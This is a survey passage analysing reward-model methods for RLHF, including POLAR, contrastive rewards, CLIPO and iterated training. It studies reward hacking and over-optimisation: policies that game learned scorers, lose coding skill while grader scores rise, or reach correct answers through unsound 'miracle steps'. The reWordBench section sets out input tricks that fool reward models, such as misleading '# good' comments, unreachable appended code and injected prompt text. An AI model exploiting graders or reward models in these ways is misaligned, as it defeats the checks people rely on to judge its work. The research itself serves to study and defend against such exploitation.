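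The researchers, some of whom had worked on MetaRM, wanted a training goal that doesn't depend on any one standard of quality. Standards can conflict, since some users want brief answers and others want long ones. A conventional reward model has to encode one standard in its parameters. POLAR takes much of its standard from the reference answer, so it should score brief candidates higher when the reference is brief.

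### From a log ratio to a question of authorship

The argument starts from the formula for the optimal policy, rearranged to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[ π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

Here π\* is the target policy and π₀ is the starting policy. Any target policy therefore has a matching reward, which is determined up to a constant for each prompt. With β = 0.1, an answer that the target policy generates with probability 0.03 and the starting policy generates with probability 0.01 gets a reward of about 0.11 plus that constant.

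Developers usually don't know the target's probabilities. If the target is a human expert or a closed commercial model, they have only some of its answers. Dou and colleagues average the log ratio over the target's answers, which gives the KL divergence between the two policies. They conclude that a reward model essentially measures how much two policies differ, and they train a network to estimate that difference from one answer by each.

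This step is loose. The divergence grows as the policies move apart, while POLAR's score is supposed to fall. The formula also compares the target with a particular starting policy, which plays no part in POLAR's training. The derivation motivates the method, but the loss determines what the scorer learns:

loss = −log σ( r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b) )

Model A writes both the reference a₁ and the candidate a₂, and model B writes the candidate b. POLAR uses the Bradley-Terry loss to train the reward model to score a₂ above b, with shared authorship with the reference replacing the usual preference label.

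The density-ratio formula for the caption scorer roughly describes the ideal score here. If the pool of models is large, the ideal score is approximately the logarithm of how many times likelier the reference's author is to write the candidate than an average model in the pool, plus a constant that depends on the prompt and reference. One reference rarely identifies its author, so the scorer has to consider how likely each model is to have written it.

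Correct answers score higher only to the extent that correctness helps tell models apart. Suppose, ignoring differences in style, that half the models in the pool answer a question correctly 90 per cent of the time and the other half 30 per cent. If the reference is correct, there is a 75 per cent chance that one of the stronger models wrote it. Another answer from the same model would then be correct with probability 0.75, compared with 0.60 for the whole pool. A correct candidate therefore scores log(0.75/0.60) = 0.22 and a wrong one log(0.25/0.40) = −0.47. If all the models were right equally often, correct and wrong candidates would get the same score.

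*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a more direct way to compare a target with a policy. The method trains a classifier to separate expert answers from the policy's own, and the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that an answer is the expert's. This compares the target with the actual policy, but the classifier can detect only the differences that its design allows, and the one in that study uses eight features of an answer, such as its length, topic and helpfulness. Dou and colleagues hope that a large network trained on many pairs of models can compare a new pair without a classifier made for that pair.

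### Pre-training on continuations

To make one training example, Dou and colleagues took the first 1 to 1,024 tokens of a document and picked two models at random from a pool. One model wrote two continuations and the other wrote one, each up to 4,096 tokens.

The pool held 184 models. Of these, 53 were base models, which have only learned to continue text, and 53 were chat models, which have learned to follow instructions. The other 78 were snapshots of one base model, InternLM3-8B, at different points in its training. Two snapshots can write very similarly, so some pairs were presumably hard to tell apart. The sampling temperature also mattered, because the continuations differed too little at low temperatures, while high temperatures distorted each model's characteristic output.

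The 7-billion-parameter scorer trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of this text. Base models wrote almost 99 per cent of it by continuing documents, so this stage of training included few answers to questions. The scorer started from InternLM2.5, an ordinary language model, and took about 160,000 GPU-hours to train. The 1.8-billion-parameter scorer took about 18,000.

Dou and colleagues also trained five smaller scorers, with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, and fitted a formula for the loss on held-out data:

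loss = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425)

If N counts parameters, the loss is 0.42 for the smallest scorer and 0.37 for the largest, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten lowers the loss by about 9 per cent. A similar formula relates the loss to computation, and both formulas fit closely. But they predict how well a scorer recognises authors, and a scorer with a lower loss is not necessarily a better reward.

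### Fine-tuning on ranked answers

The second stage uses 150,000 prompts, mostly from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with three answers each. Annotators ranked the answers from best to worst. The best becomes the reference, and the scorer learns to rate the second-best above the worst:

loss = −log σ( r(x, best, second) − r(x, best, worst) )

For most prompts, Dou and colleagues kept the two answers already in the dataset and added one by GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3, which were among the strongest models of the time. Yet they describe the three answers as coming from one policy, and the ranking as a substitute for differences in authorship. This stage took about 8 GPU-hours for the larger scorer.

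POLAR has the linear head of an ordinary preference reward model, but takes the prompt, reference and candidate as one sequence. Unlike CARP, it can therefore compare one text with another point by point.

InternLM's *POLAR* repository, which links to the downloadable scorers, gives example scores. When the question is the capital of China and the reference is "Beijing", the larger scorer gives "Beijing" −0.57 and "Shanghai" −11.03. Open-ended tasks are less clear-cut. For a witty one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*, an exact copy of the reference scores 0.47. A good summary with a different joke scores −6.92, only slightly above the −7.71 for a near-copy that wrongly puts wizards in the story. Resemblance to the reference and quality both affect the score, and here they almost cancel out.

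### Preference accuracy

For the preference tests, Dou and colleagues used 3,162 questions from the RMB benchmark and a set of real user requests. The top-ranked answer to each question served as the reference, and the scorer had to order the next two. They highlight gains over the best existing reward models, from 54.8 to 81.0 per cent on science and technology questions (STEM) and from 57.9 to 85.5 per cent on creative writing. The detailed results are less one-sided. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

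| Scorer | STEM | Creative writing | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | 52.4 | 51.3 | 66.7 |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B, shown the reference | 60.7 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | 54.8 | 56.6 | 72.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B, shown the reference | 52.4 | 60.5 | 70.6 |
| Embedding similarity to the reference | 72.9 | 78.1 | 65.5 |
| POLAR-1.8B, pre-training only | 66.7 | 64.5 | 66.3 |
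| POLAR-1.8B | 79.8 | 85.5 | 74.0 |
| POLAR-7B | 81.0 | 85.5 | 76.3 |

Some existing reward models scored higher than the headline baselines when the prompt included the reference. POLAR-7B leads those results by about 20 points on STEM and 25 on creative writing, which are two of its best categories. Across all questions, it leads Skywork-Reward-27B by 3.9 points.

The categories are small. Apart from the embedding row, all the percentages are consistent with 84 STEM questions and 76 creative writing questions. A 20-point lead on 84 questions is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The reasoning category seems to have had only 13 questions, too few to draw conclusions from.

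Having a good reference explains much of POLAR's lead in these two categories. Measuring how similar each candidate's embedding is to the reference's, using a general-purpose OpenAI model, gave 72.9 and 78.1 per cent. The comparison is approximate because the embedding percentages aren't consistent with the same numbers of questions. Embedding similarity did much worse in other categories, with 47.1 per cent on coding.

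Pre-training alone gave 66.3 per cent accuracy over all questions, about 16 points above guessing, and fine-tuning on the human rankings added 7.7 points. A scorer that learns to recognise which model wrote an answer therefore also seems to learn a good deal about human preferences, which fits the example of stronger and weaker models.

### Training policies with POLAR

Dou and colleagues then used PPO to train four policies on 1.25 million prompts. GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reference answers. The existing reward models scored answers without references and worked better that way in training. The table gives the average score on 20 benchmarks.

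| Scorer used for PPO | InternLM3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.49 | 47.36 | 54.95 | 64.49 |
| InternLM2-Reward-7B | 57.82 | 48.06 | 54.95 | 64.29 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | 58.34 | 49.44 | 57.84 | 66.64 |
| WorldPM-72B | 60.49 | 49.64 | 58.83 | 67.15 |
| POLAR-1.8B | 62.60 | 52.71 | 60.35 | 68.55 |
| POLAR-7B | 63.18 | 56.33 | 60.90 | 70.47 |

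Both versions of POLAR beat every other scorer, including the 72-billion-parameter reward model WorldPM, on all four policies. This is the strongest result in the paper, but about 60 per cent of the gain in average score from POLAR-7B on Llama and the larger Qwen comes from AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench, three benchmarks in which a language model grades open-ended answers. The references came from leading language models, so a policy that picked up their style might score higher with such a grader without being more useful. The tables don't include answer lengths, which often affect these grades.

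Llama also improved on some tests where style matters less. Its score rose from 83.4 to 88.4 on the GSM8K maths problems and from 29.8 to 39.9 on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about short narratives, its score fell from 60.7 to 50.7.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) warns that Qwen models can improve in reinforcement learning even when the rewards are random. Dou and colleagues did not run a random-reward control, but PPO with InternLM2-Reward-7B barely changed either Qwen policy's performance, so training alone is unlikely to explain POLAR's gains.

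Training with that reward model also lowered Llama's coding score from 70.69 to 59.24, even though its average rose slightly, from 47.36 to 48.06. On HumanEval, which tests whether short programs work, Llama dropped from 71.3 to 54.3, while its AlpacaEval score doubled from 23.7 to 48.6. The training prompts were mostly general requests, so the policy could learn to write answers that scored well while losing an ability the reward rarely measured. InternLM2-Reward-20B did similar damage, but WorldPM left the coding score at 70.86, so not all conventional reward models have this fault. With POLAR-7B, the coding score rose to 72.14.

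### References, pre-training and imitation

Unlike a conventional reward model, POLAR has both a reference and a pre-training stage. To separate their effects, Dou and colleagues trained two simpler scorers on the same human rankings, one with neither feature and one with references only. They then used each of the three scorers to train InternLM3-8B, which averaged 56.49 before PPO.

| Scorer | Preference accuracy, 1.8B | Preference accuracy, 7B | Policy average, 1.8B | Policy average, 7B |
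|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 63.3% | 70.8% | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| References only | 72.6% | 76.5% | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| References and pre-training | 74.0% | 76.3% | 62.60 | 63.18 |

At 7 billion parameters, the whole improvement in preference accuracy comes from references and none from pre-training. In policy training, however, references raise the policy's average by 1.03 points and pre-training raises it by a further 2.42. Dou and colleagues averaged several runs but give no margins of error, though the order is the same at both sizes.

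Pre-training helps mostly on open-ended tasks. At 7 billion parameters, it raised the policy's AlpacaEval score from 57.9 to 68.7 and its WildBench score from 28.1 to 39.8, while the average for knowledge tests rose only from 64.06 to 64.46. A scorer pre-trained on comparisons of many models' writing may well give more useful rewards for style and presentation.

The experiment doesn't show that the authorship objective itself caused the benefit. The larger scorer started from InternLM2.5, which had been trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and POLAR's pre-training nearly doubled that amount. Much of the new text came from more recent models. A fairer control would train InternLM2.5 on the same continuations with ordinary next-token prediction, then fine-tune it on the rankings.

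The references might also have helped simply by showing the policy good answers. To test this, Dou and colleagues trained three of the policies to imitate the references. This barely changed the average scores of InternLM3-8B (56.49 to 56.44) and Qwen2.5-7B (54.95 to 54.66). Qwen2.5-32B rose from 64.49 to 65.82, compared with 70.47 when trained with POLAR.

Imitation requires a policy to reproduce the exact words of four different models, while reinforcement learning only makes the policy's own better answers more common. That may explain why imitation raised Qwen2.5-7B's AlpacaEval score from 37.0 to 56.4 but cut its WildBench score from 24.3 to 2.8. In the Tibetan translation study by Zhang and colleagues, imitation did better than reinforcement learning. Translation has fewer good answers, so copying a reference does less harm.

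### Equal accuracy, unequal policies

Dou and colleagues treat the two sizes of POLAR as about equal on preference tests, where they scored 74.0 and 76.3 per cent. In policy training, the larger scorer led by 3.6 points on Llama and 1.9 on Qwen2.5-32B, but by only about 0.6 on each of the other two policies. The researchers conclude that preference tests do not capture everything that makes a scorer useful in training. The ablation is clearer evidence for this, since at 7 billion parameters pre-training improved the policy but not preference accuracy. One reason may be that PPO also depends on the size of score differences, which preference accuracy does not measure.

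*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch with judges that write out a verdict. When the judges reasoned first, the policy that learned from a specially trained 4-billion-parameter judge reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. By then, the policy that learned from the same judge model without the special training was at 542. When the judges answered without reasoning, the policy that learned from the specially trained judge stayed ahead throughout. The paper also compared judges at different stages of training and found that the most accurate judge on fixed tests need not be the best reward.

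### How far POLAR generalises

Dou and colleagues claim that POLAR generalises well beyond its training data. The 20 benchmarks cover many subjects, but they test the policy trained with POLAR, and POLAR never graded the benchmark answers. During PPO, it scored answers to prompts from UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and real user requests. Its fine-tuning prompts came from the same kinds of source, though the two sets shared no prompts. The models that wrote the reference answers had also supplied answers for fine-tuning.

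POLAR's pre-training had also included text from three of the four starting policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and both Qwen models, and from 78 snapshots of the base model behind the fourth, InternLM3-8B. The policies' writing changed during PPO, so POLAR did score some new responses, but the study doesn't measure how its reliability changed during training.

A controlled test, like the one Hong and colleagues built for ordinary reward models, would leave whole families of models out of both training stages. The paper also does not plot a gold score over the course of training. The repository's statement that POLAR greatly reduces reward hacking therefore rests on indirect evidence, mainly the final benchmark scores.

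POLAR was later used on a wider range of tasks, but none of these uses isolates its contribution. InternLM reports a run on Qwen3-8B, a newer policy with a reasoning mode, in which the WildBench score rose from 58.4 to 72.1, the score on the coding test MBPP rose from 83.7 to 93.0, and competition maths scores rose by about a point or less. InternLM compares this policy only with the same model before the run. In *Intern-S1*, Bai, Cai and colleagues (2025) used POLAR-7B as the main reward for open-ended requests when they trained a large scientific model. They trained it at the same time with other rewards for tasks with checkable answers, so its benchmark results don't show how much POLAR helped.

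*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies POLAR to the task furthest from its training data. The team trained two 30-billion-parameter models, one to review scientific papers and the other to write the authors' replies. POLAR-7B scored their outputs against reviews and replies written by people. The reward was 2 · tanh(s/10), where s is POLAR's raw score; this function flattens extreme scores. Other rewards covered format, the use of a search tool and accurate citations.

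Su and colleagues also asked people to compare each system's text with the human-written reference. The table gives each system's average POLAR score and the share of comparisons it won.

| System | Reviews: POLAR | Reviews: wins | Replies: POLAR | Replies: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −0.91 | 85% | −0.84 | 80% |
| The same model before training | −2.36 | 80% | −2.16 | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | −2.05 | 90% | −1.66 | 55% |
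| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67 | 45% | −2.77 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | −4.26 | 25% | −2.82 | 35% |

POLAR ranks the systems almost as people do, swapping one adjacent pair in each task, which is encouraging on such unusual texts. For reviews, it ranks the model trained on its score above GPT-5.2, although people preferred GPT-5.2 slightly more often. Either over-optimisation or chance could explain this. All the win rates are multiples of 5 per cent, which suggests about 20 comparisons per system. If so, the two models are one comparison apart.

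The gain from training is just as uncertain. An increase from 80 to 85 per cent would also be a single comparison, and POLAR could account for little of it. The average scores imply that the total reward for reviews rose by about 3.9 during training, with roughly 0.3 coming from POLAR's part of the reward. Most of the rest came from better citations.

### A reference for every prompt

POLAR needs a good reference answer to every prompt before training can begin. Having other language models write these answers makes this affordable, and Dou and colleagues did so for their 1.25 million prompts. They also report early signs that a reference answer can come from a different prompt with similar reasoning, but give no figures.

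POLAR's scores depend on the form of the reference as well as its content. When the reference is one sentence saying that "strawberry" has three r's, an identical answer scores 0.69. In another InternLM example, the reference spells out the word before giving the same total, and the one-sentence answer scores −6.71 even though it is correct. With that longer reference, an answer that counts three r's but concludes that there are two scores only slightly lower, at −7.13. A policy trained on references that show their working may learn to show its own even for questions that don't need it.

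The method could also hold back a policy that writes better answers than its references. This problem would rarely have arisen in the main experiments, where the references mostly came from much stronger models than the policies. The peer-review study is closer to a test, since people already preferred the untrained model's reviews to the human references 80 per cent of the time. Training towards those references didn't lower the win rate, but POLAR contributed only a small part of the reward.

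References are probably most useful where the policy is weak. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* tested a reward that needs no reference answer, using problems whose answers were known. On 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly got wrong, training with this reward still improved the policy, but by less than training with the answer key did.

A reference doesn't prevent reward hacking either, at least with a scorer other than POLAR. When *Echo-N1* (2025), a study of emotionally supportive dialogue, used WorldPM's raw score as the reward, hacking appeared after about 3,000 training samples. When it instead used WorldPM's probability that the policy's answer would beat a fixed reference, hacking appeared after about 4,000. Part of the delay may come from the change of scale, because a probability can't exceed 1, so there is less to gain from raising an already high score.

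## Contrasting responses while the policy is being trained

Most of the scorers described so far finish training before policy training begins. Two other methods compare responses as part of reinforcement learning. One compares each new response with older responses to the same prompt, and the other trains a small scorer on the policy's latest responses.

### Subtracting a baseline score

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, change the reward without changing the reward model. They train an ordinary preference reward model and then freeze it. The contrast comes from how PPO uses its scores:

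1. Before policy training, sample up to five baseline responses to each prompt from the starting model.
2. Score them with the reward model and take the average.
3. During PPO, subtract this average from the score of every new response to that prompt.

Suppose the starting model's baseline responses score an average of 4.5 on an easy prompt and −1.0 on a hard one. During training, a new response to the easy prompt scores 5.0, which is 4 points higher than a new response to the hard prompt, at 1.0. Subtracting each prompt's baseline average gives rewards of 0.5 and 2.0, so the response that improved more gets the larger reward. The Bradley-Terry loss does not fix a zero point for each prompt's scores, and the subtraction sets it at the starting model's average score on that prompt.

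Subtracting a baseline that is the same for every response to a prompt changes very little in theory, because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In PPO, a perfect value function would also make the subtraction redundant. In practice, the value function has to learn each prompt's usual score, and the subtraction makes that easier. In GRPO, the baseline cancels exactly because GRPO already subtracts the current group's average reward.

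Shen and colleagues also rescale the differences so that their running average matches that of the raw scores. Unlike the subtraction, this changes the optimal policy. If raw scores average 4 and differences average 1, every reward becomes four times as large, which has the same effect as dividing the KL penalty's β by four. The scaling factor is also unstable early in training, when the policy still writes like the starting model and the differences average about zero. Comparing the method with ordinary PPO therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the subtraction.

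The table compares the method with ordinary PPO, using policies built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people voted on the pairs where it called a tie or its two judgments conflicted.

| Task | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 32.4% | 52.9% | 14.7% |
| Helpfulness | 48.0% | 22.5% | 29.5% |
| Summaries | 59.0% | 13.0% | 31.0% |
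| PKU safety prompts | 36.7% | 32.7% | 30.6% |

The paper has some misprints. The summary row adds up to 103 per cent. For helpfulness, the main results repeat the figures from a different comparison, so the helpfulness row above uses figures from a later experiment. With about 100 prompts per task, each of the first three leads is two to three standard errors. The fourth could be due to chance, even though it seems to be based on about 300 prompts.

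Two outside reward models also scored the method's responses on HH-RLHF higher than ordinary PPO's, one 54.4 per cent of the time and the other 77.2 per cent. With Mistral 7B as the policy, the MT-Bench score was 6.90, against 6.88 for ordinary PPO. Resistance to attack improved more clearly, as the success rate of prompts designed to elicit dangerous answers fell from 11.6 to 4.3 per cent.

None of this shows whether the reward became harder to exploit. The researchers didn't track a gold score during training. They also selected the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts, which would favour an over-optimised policy if there was one.

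### Does the subtraction penalise uncertainty?

Shen and colleagues claim that their reward gives less weight to prompts on which the reward model is unreliable. They support this with a theorem about scores that are either 0 or 1. Let c₀ be the probability that a bad response gets a 1 and c₁ the probability that a good response gets a 0. According to the theorem, the average contrastive reward is

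(1 − c₀ − c₁) · P(new and baseline scores differ) · (2 · P(new response is good) − 1)

The first factor shrinks as errors become more common, but the plain reward shrinks in the same way. If c₀ and c₁ are both 0.4, a good response scores 0.6 on average and a bad one 0.4, so the gap between them is 0.2 instead of 1. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 gives 0.1 and −0.1, and the gap is still 0.2. The noise reduces the prompt's influence, and subtracting the baseline doesn't reduce it further.

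The theorem also fails in a simple case. At the start of training, the new and baseline responses come from the same model, so the average difference must be zero. Suppose the reward model makes no errors and 80 per cent of responses are good. Two independent responses then get different scores 32 per cent of the time, and the formula gives 1 × 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.19. The proof wrongly assumes that the two scores are equally likely to match whether the new response is good or bad. In this example, they match 80 per cent of the time if it is good and 20 per cent if it is bad.

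A trained reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so its errors don't vary randomly from one scoring to the next. If it overrates some quirk by 5 points and the baseline responses lack that quirk, all 5 points remain in the contrastive reward. Subtracting the baseline score removes only errors that affect all responses to a prompt equally, and those don't change the optimal policy.

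Limiting the size of the difference deals with large overestimates more directly. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) pass the difference through a sigmoid, so the reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new response beats the baseline. A response 2 points above the baseline gets 0.88. If the reward model overrates it by another 5 points, its reward rises only to 0.999.

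In their main test, a small Gemma model trained with ordinary PPO beat the starting model only 0.1 per cent of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0, after adjusting for length. With the sigmoid it won 70.8 per cent of the time, and one baseline response per prompt worked about as well as ten. Applying the sigmoid to the raw score, without a baseline, did much worse. However, rescaling rewards to the range seen so far gave a win rate of 67.0 per cent, so much of the benefit may come from bounding the reward. The comparison didn't include the unbounded subtraction used by Shen and colleagues.

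The sigmoid doesn't change how the reward model ranks responses, so it can slow exploitation but can't correct a wrong preference. When Fu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on the plain reward, the win rate fell from about 68 to 52 per cent while the reward kept rising. The same pattern appeared with the sigmoid, but the win rate ended near 62 per cent.

### CLIPO: rewarding similar correct solutions

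When a program checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem, a sound derivation and a lucky guess get the same reward. *CLIPO* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a contrastive score to separate them, on the assumption that correct solutions to a problem share the same underlying logic while mistakes are unrelated to one another.

GRPO already contrasts right answers with wrong ones. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) proves that, apart from the KL penalty, its objective for each problem is

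√(p(1 − p)) · (average score of right answers − average score of wrong answers)

Here p is the share of right answers, and a response's score measures how much likelier the policy has made its words since sampling it. Every right answer in a group gets the same credit. CLIPO adds differences among the right answers:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to a problem, and a program checks their final answers.
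2. For each solution, CLIPO averages the policy's last-layer hidden states. A linear head turns the average into a vector of 512 or 2,048 numbers.
3. For each correct solution, it picks another correct one at random as the match. The rest of the group serve as negatives, including any other correct solutions.
4. It computes the InfoNCE loss over the group from the cosine similarities, with temperature τ, and updates the head to reduce it.
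5. A correct solution gets a reward of 1 + max(−0.2 · loss, −0.5), and a wrong one gets 0.

A correct solution therefore earns at least 0.5. The method uses the contrastive score only when a group has at least two correct solutions and one wrong one.

Suppose three of the four solutions in a group are correct and τ = 0.05. One correct solution has similarity 0.90 to its match, 0.85 to the other correct solution and 0.80 to the wrong one. Its loss, which as usual leaves out its similarity to itself, is 0.41, and its reward is 0.92. In another such group, a correct solution has similarity 0.70 to both other correct solutions and 0.80 to the wrong one. Its loss is 2.24 and its reward is 0.55.

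This can make unusual correct solutions rarer. Suppose that in a group of 16, twelve correct solutions get a reward of 0.92, three unusual but correct ones get 0.55, and one wrong solution gets 0. The average is 0.79, so GRPO lowers the probability of the three unusual solutions. That is useful if their reasoning is faulty, but harmful if they use a different valid method.

### Results on altered problems

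Cui and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K and a 7-billion-parameter one on MATH. Some of the test sets alter familiar problems. GSM8K-Symbolic changes names and numbers, and P1 and P2 add one and two conditions, respectively. The original method still works on the simple version of Math-Perturb, but the hard version requires a different one. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The last column shows the results when the researchers never updated the head.

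| Test set | GRPO | With CLIPO | With frozen head |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.8 | 88.0 | 88.6 |
| GSM8K-Symbolic | 84.0 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| GSM8K-P1 | 73.1 | 74.6 | 73.5 |
| GSM8K-P2 | 50.8 | 54.2 | 51.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.9 | 76.9 | 75.6 |
| Average of all eight sets | 62.1 | 63.3 | 62.5 |
| MATH500 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 76.8 |
| Math-Perturb, simple | 64.8 | 67.2 | 64.8 |
| Math-Perturb, hard | 37.9 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
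| AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 7.5 |
| Average of all six sets | 42.3 | 43.6 | 42.6 |

CLIPO's gains are small on familiar problems and larger on several of the altered ones. When the researchers also added it to three other algorithms related to GRPO, it improved all three on the simple version of Math-Perturb, by 0.5 to 2.9 points. On the hard version, it improved one by 1.6 points and made the other two slightly worse. A reward for resembling other correct solutions could well produce this pattern, since it favours the usual method, but the differences are small enough that chance could also explain them.

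The size of the overall gain is uncertain. The paper lists 0.05 as the default temperature, but the MATH results above come from a run at 0.02, which had the best average of the five temperatures tested on these same benchmarks. At 0.05, the average gain over GRPO was 0.8 points instead of 1.35. For the GSM8K model, a run at 0.05 in the temperature comparison had an average gain of 0.7 points, compared with 1.1 in the main results. These differences are large relative to the gains. The average gain was 1.3 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.5 on a DeepSeek model already trained to reason.

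Freezing the head left about 30 per cent of the average gain in both experiments. Training the head seems to matter, especially on P1 and P2, although the frozen version did slightly better on GSM8K itself. A frozen head may provide little signal because solutions to the same problem tend to have similar hidden states. If all 16 solutions were equally similar, the loss would be 2.71 and every correct solution would get the minimum reward of 0.5. GRPO would then treat the correct solutions alike, as it does without CLIPO.

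This experiment shows that training the head helps, but not whether continuing to update it does. A better test would be to train the head on early solutions, freeze it, and compare it with one that keeps learning. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the head takes its input from the policy's hidden states, which change throughout training.

### What updating the scorer can and can't fix

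Updating a reward model on the policy's latest responses can reduce the mismatch between its training data and the responses it scores. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds with a small, 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a gold reward model labelled the latest policy's responses, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then a new policy. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training reward models on the labels from all rounds worked much better than training on only the newest. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was also safer, because a policy that had already over-optimised often failed to recover.

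Those updates used new judgements of quality, which MetaRM lacked. The caption scorer trained on the policy's checked errors relied on answer keys and object lists, and CLIPO needs a program that has the right answer.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also uses such a program to update a full reward model at every step of policy training. The preferred response is one of the policy's own solutions that the program marks as correct. Another language model rewrites that solution to reach a wrong answer, producing the rejected response. In a test, 96 per cent of the answers the program accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63 per cent of all correct answers because it missed unusual formats. The average gain in accuracy was just 0.54 points. Because a different model writes the rejected responses, the reward model could learn to detect the rewriting, much as some story and caption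 scorers learned to detect authorship.

A more basic problem with checking only the final answer is that correct solutions can share a flaw. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined solutions from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only on whether its answers were right. They found six recurring kinds of unsound reasoning behind correct answers. One was to test a few cases and declare a rule proved. Another was the "miracle step", in which the right answer appears without a derivation, probably often because the model has memorised it. On 32 problems, the model reached the right answer at least once in 32 attempts, but every correct solution was flawed.

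On such problems, CLIPO would have only flawed solutions to use as matches. Flawed solutions can also get more reward than sound ones when both are present. Suppose 12 solutions have the right answer, but nine use the same faulty shortcut and three use a valid proof. A faulty solution then has a 73 per cent chance of being matched with another faulty one, while a valid proof has only an 18 per cent chance of being matched with another valid one. If solutions that use the same approach have similar vectors, the shortcut gets the higher reward on average. Continuing to update the head would reinforce this, because the shortcut would become more common among the solutions with right answers that it learns from. Cui and colleagues measured only final answers, so their results don't show whether CLIPO made the reasoning sounder.

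Mang and colleagues instead rewarded the reasoning, using a language model to grade each full solution against a rubric written for that problem. This reduced miracle steps by 71 per cent. On AIME 2024, the share of problems that the policy solved with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7 to 62.6 per cent. However, the method needs a rubric for every problem, and a policy can also learn to exploit a rubric judge, as happened with the medical questions in *Rubric Dropout*.

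## Testing reward models on reworded and unfamiliar inputs

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed benchmark, because training a policy with every candidate would be expensive. But the good and bad responses in a benchmark may differ in ways unrelated to quality, and a reward model that relies on those differences will do worse on other text. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by altering the prompts and responses in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Leading reward models became less accurate, and some changes made most of them less accurate than random guessing.

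### Twenty-eight changes to the same questions

Ten of the changes imitate noise that a reward model might encounter in use, such as paraphrases, typing errors and speech-recognition mistakes. One paraphrase changes "Name two animal species that live in the ocean" to "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea" and also rewords both responses. Nine other changes follow fixed templates. One of these copies the better response into the prompt and adds an instruction to ignore it.

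The remaining nine apply to particular subjects. In RewardBench's maths questions, every correct solution has its answer in a box and every wrong one has it under an "Answer" heading, so a scorer could rank them all correctly without checking any maths. Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats. For Python questions, they added the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one. Python ignores comments, so both programs run as before.

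Some changes, such as putting stray quotation marks around a response, make the writing worse and may justify a lower score. But if both responses have the same flaw, their ranking should not change. The researchers therefore measured preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better response higher, which would be 50 per cent by guessing.

The tests covered seven reward models and three language models that act as judges. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after seven of the changes to the inputs. Skywork-Reward-8B and InternLM2-Reward-20B score one response at a time, while Skywork-Critic-70B reads both responses and picks one.

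| Change | Skywork-Reward-8B | InternLM2-Reward-20B | Skywork-Critic-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Lookalike letters from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Better response copied into the prompt | 91 → 82 | 92 → 83 | 95 → 81 |
| Maths answer formats swapped | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
| "# bad" in both programs | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 | 99 → 99 |
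| "# bad" in the correct program, "# good" in the wrong one | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |
| Each program followed by the other | 93 → 15 | 96 → 39 | 99 → 49 |

In the code tests, adding "# bad" to both programs made almost no difference to these three models, so the mere presence of a comment doesn't explain their lower accuracy. When the comments differ, the models apparently use them as evidence about the code. Eight of the ten models fell below 50 per cent on this change. In the last row, the added program comes after a return statement and never runs, but most models still scored below chance.

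Swapping the maths formats had a smaller effect. A reward model that relied entirely on format would have dropped to zero accuracy, so Skywork-Reward-8B was still scoring most solutions on something other than format. But the swap must have reversed its ranking of at least a fifth of the pairs.

A drop in accuracy doesn't always mean that a reward model is sensitive to wording. One template puts the prompt into a cipher that shifts each letter by two places, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy fell from 92 to 19 per cent on it. This is mostly a missing skill, since a model that can't decode the question can't judge the responses to it. The paraphrases may also sometimes change the meaning, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of them by hand.

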